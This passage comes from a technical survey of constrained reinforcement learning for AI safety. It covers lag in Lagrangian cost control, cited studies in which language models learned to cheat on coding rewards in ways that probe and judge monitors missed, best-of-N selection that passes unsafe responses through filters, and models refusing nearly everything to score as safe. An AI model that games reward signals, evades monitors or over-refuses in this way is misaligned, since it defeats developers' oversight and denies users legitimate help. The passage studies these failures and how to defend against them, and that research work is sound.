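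*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still attributes the poor safety of off-policy Lagrangian and PID Lagrangian methods to underestimated costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds an extra cost near states where the agent has previously incurred high costs. The method increases this extra cost when the latest cost estimate is too low, so one feedback loop corrects the estimate that another uses.

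### Target drift

Stooke and colleagues used separate critics for reward and cost because a combined critic becomes outdated when λ changes. *Why Dedicated Critics* (ICML 2026) analyses this error, which it calls target drift, for a single critic that estimates the λ-weighted mixture of several costs.

For example, if a state has a cost of 4, λ rises by 0.1 per update, and the critic closes a tenth of the gap to its target each time, then the weighted cost rises by 0.4 per update and the critic's estimate ends up 3.6 behind it. The estimate is too low while λ is rising, which is when the cost is over its limit, and too high while λ is falling. This adds further lag to the loop.

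The paper proves that target drift biases a mixed critic but not separate critics for the reward and each constraint. In a realistic power-system environment with several constraints, agents with separate critics satisfied the constraints, while those with a mixed critic did not. Target drift should fade if the multipliers settle, but deception should persist because it is part of the equilibrium.

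### Evidence that policies exploit learned cost signals

Developers adjust λ according to learned harm scores, but few experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether the policy has learned to exploit errors in those scores, and many could not detect it. Chittepu and colleagues, for instance, plotted the harmfulness of HC-RLHF's responses using a cost model they had trained themselves, so a harmful response that exploited the model's errors would appear safe. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that the safety constraints are well specified and the reward is unreliable.

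*IR³* (2026) uses the multiplier λ to limit reward hacking (earning reward in ways that developers did not intend). The paper describes λ as an "automatic thermostat" and claims to guarantee that hacking stays below a ceiling once training converges. But the controller acts on an estimated hacking score, so the guarantee covers only the estimate.

*Safety as a Budget* is better placed to detect exploitation because an independent judge measures harm on new prompts. The problem it found was a bias in the scorer, which overstated refusals. The design also closed one loophole in advance by having the scorer judge only the response. Scorers that judge the harmfulness of the prompt flag too many harmless prompts, so a model could gain by refusing everything.

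Experiments with fixed penalties provide stronger evidence of exploitation. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on programming problems with a loophole that let it collect the reward without solving them. They subtracted a penalty from the reward when a detector caught the model cheating. The detector was either a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations, or another language model acting as a judge. With both kinds, the model still learned to cheat in most runs, and it learned to cheat in ways the detector missed.

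In the same experiment, Wong and colleagues also made artificial detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time by randomly flipping some perfect labels. These matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for the model to learn and exploit. With the 90% detector, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25.

Light penalties did not stop the cheating, and heavier ones suppressed it more but made evasion more likely. With the heaviest penalty, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only wrong answers. A controller that keeps raising λ would move through this range, from penalties too weak to have an effect to ones that make evasion worthwhile.

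*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports partly contrary evidence. When detectors influenced training only through the reward, hacking stayed low in all three runs for each detector, and the detectors still flagged nearly all of a set of hacking examples afterwards. When the penalty went directly into the training loss, the detectors flagged none of the examples. A loss penalty lets training change the activations that a detector reads. But Wong and colleagues saw their model's activations shift even with reward penalties, so keeping a detector out of the loss does not always protect it.

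Training on a learned safety score can also reduce harm. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), rewarding a Llama model according to a judge's probability of safety cut the success rate of attacks from the HarmBench test set to 4% and 15% in two tests. Turning the probability into a yes-or-no verdict weakened the effect. The training also made the model less helpful, and all 15 saved versions did worse than the original on a general benchmark. Adding a reward for helpfulness removed most of this decline.

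*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar shortcut. A model rewarded only by a safety classifier became almost perfectly safe by refusing a very large share of requests. After the developers added a penalty for excessive refusals, the model's safety score from WildGuard, a separate classifier, still rose from about 60 to over 97. Refusing does avoid harm, so the model had found an easy way to be safe without hiding any harm.

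### Selecting responses that a safety filter misses

Even without any training, a safety filter's errors can also let harmful responses through. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, define safety hacking as choosing a response that passes a learned safety check but is unsafe. They sampled up to 256 responses to each harmful prompt, removed those that a safety filter rejected, and returned the remaining response with the highest reward-model score. They used another classifier's labels as ground truth.

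The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one response per prompt to 13.4% with 256, because the reward model often scored unsafe responses that passed the filter above safe ones. With a different reward model and the same filter, the share fell to 6.8%. A filter's average accuracy therefore does not determine how safe the final responses are. If 1% of samples are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe response, the method returns one of them 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500.

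### Retraining the cost model

A cost model can learn to recognise new exploits if developers label the policy's latest outputs and train the model on them, as Safe RLHF did between rounds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) does this during policy training, using labels for a fairly small number of new episodes. However, the labels always lag behind the policy, and they help only if the labellers recognise the harm. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on outputs from three earlier runs. The probe suppressed cheating in new runs, but the model's activations still shifted in ways that evaded it.

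In the worked example, reducing k from 9 to 3 lowers the true cost only from 2.8 to 2.5. Developers would have to reduce k to about 0.05 to bring the true cost within 0.1 of the limit.

Retraining also disturbs the controller. If a new sensor detected every contact at k = 9, the measured cost would jump from 1 to 2.8 while λ was still 0.2. The controller would then have to raise λ to 2, which under dual ascent takes a total excess of at least 1.8/K_I. A fast, well-damped controller is useful here because the measurement is now accurate.

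### Ensembles and pessimistic estimates

Like an ensemble of reward models, an ensemble of cost models gives little protection against errors that its members share, and even different models can share errors. In three runs by Wong and colleagues, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three other judges not used in training. All the judges had performed similarly before training, but when Wong and colleagues trained against each in turn, the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy.

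How developers combine the estimates also matters. If a second sensor covers the robot's blind side perfectly at k = 9, averaging the two readings still leaves the true cost at 2.38, while using the higher reading lowers it to 1. But the higher of two noisy readings is too high on average, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary. This pessimism can also shrink the differences between actions, so the policy gets little guidance about which ones are safer.

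Wachi and colleagues tested a pessimistic selection rule that limits how strongly the reward model can favour any response. This also limits how far selection can amplify the filter's mistakes, but the rule cannot detect them. With the second reward model, the rule returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection.

### Stricter limits

Lowering the limit fully corrects a constant bias, but it is a weak remedy for deception. With a limit of d, the true cost in the worked example is

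3 − (3 − d)/(1 + k)

At k = 9, lowering the limit from 1 to 0 reduces the true cost only from 2.8 to 2.7, while the deception g grows from 1.8 to 2.7. Reaching a true cost of 1 would require a limit of −17, which is impossible because a count of contacts cannot be negative. Developers who do not know k also cannot tell how much to tighten the limit.

### A measure outside the loop

Developers can audit the policy with a measure of harm that is kept out of training, such as human judgements of a random sample of responses. Because λ is not applied to this measure, the policy is not trained to exploit its errors, and a gap between it and the measured cost suggests that the measured cost is a poor proxy for harm. In the worked example, an accurate audit would immediately show a true cost of 2.8. Someone would still have to decide what to change.

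A separate classifier is cheaper than human labels but may make the same mistakes as the cost model, as the judges did in the tests by Wong and colleagues. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that several safety classifiers treat refusal wording as a sign of safety, and attributed this to unbalanced training data.

Audits are also imprecise when harm is rare. If 2% of responses are harmful, a sample of 500 will contain about 10 of them, give or take 3, so a rise from 2% to 2.5% would probably go unnoticed. An audit also becomes part of the feedback loop once developers act on it, for example by using it to set the limit or to choose among saved versions. They are then selecting for low audit scores, so they need fresh judgements, preferably from different people or a different method, to test the version they intend to release.
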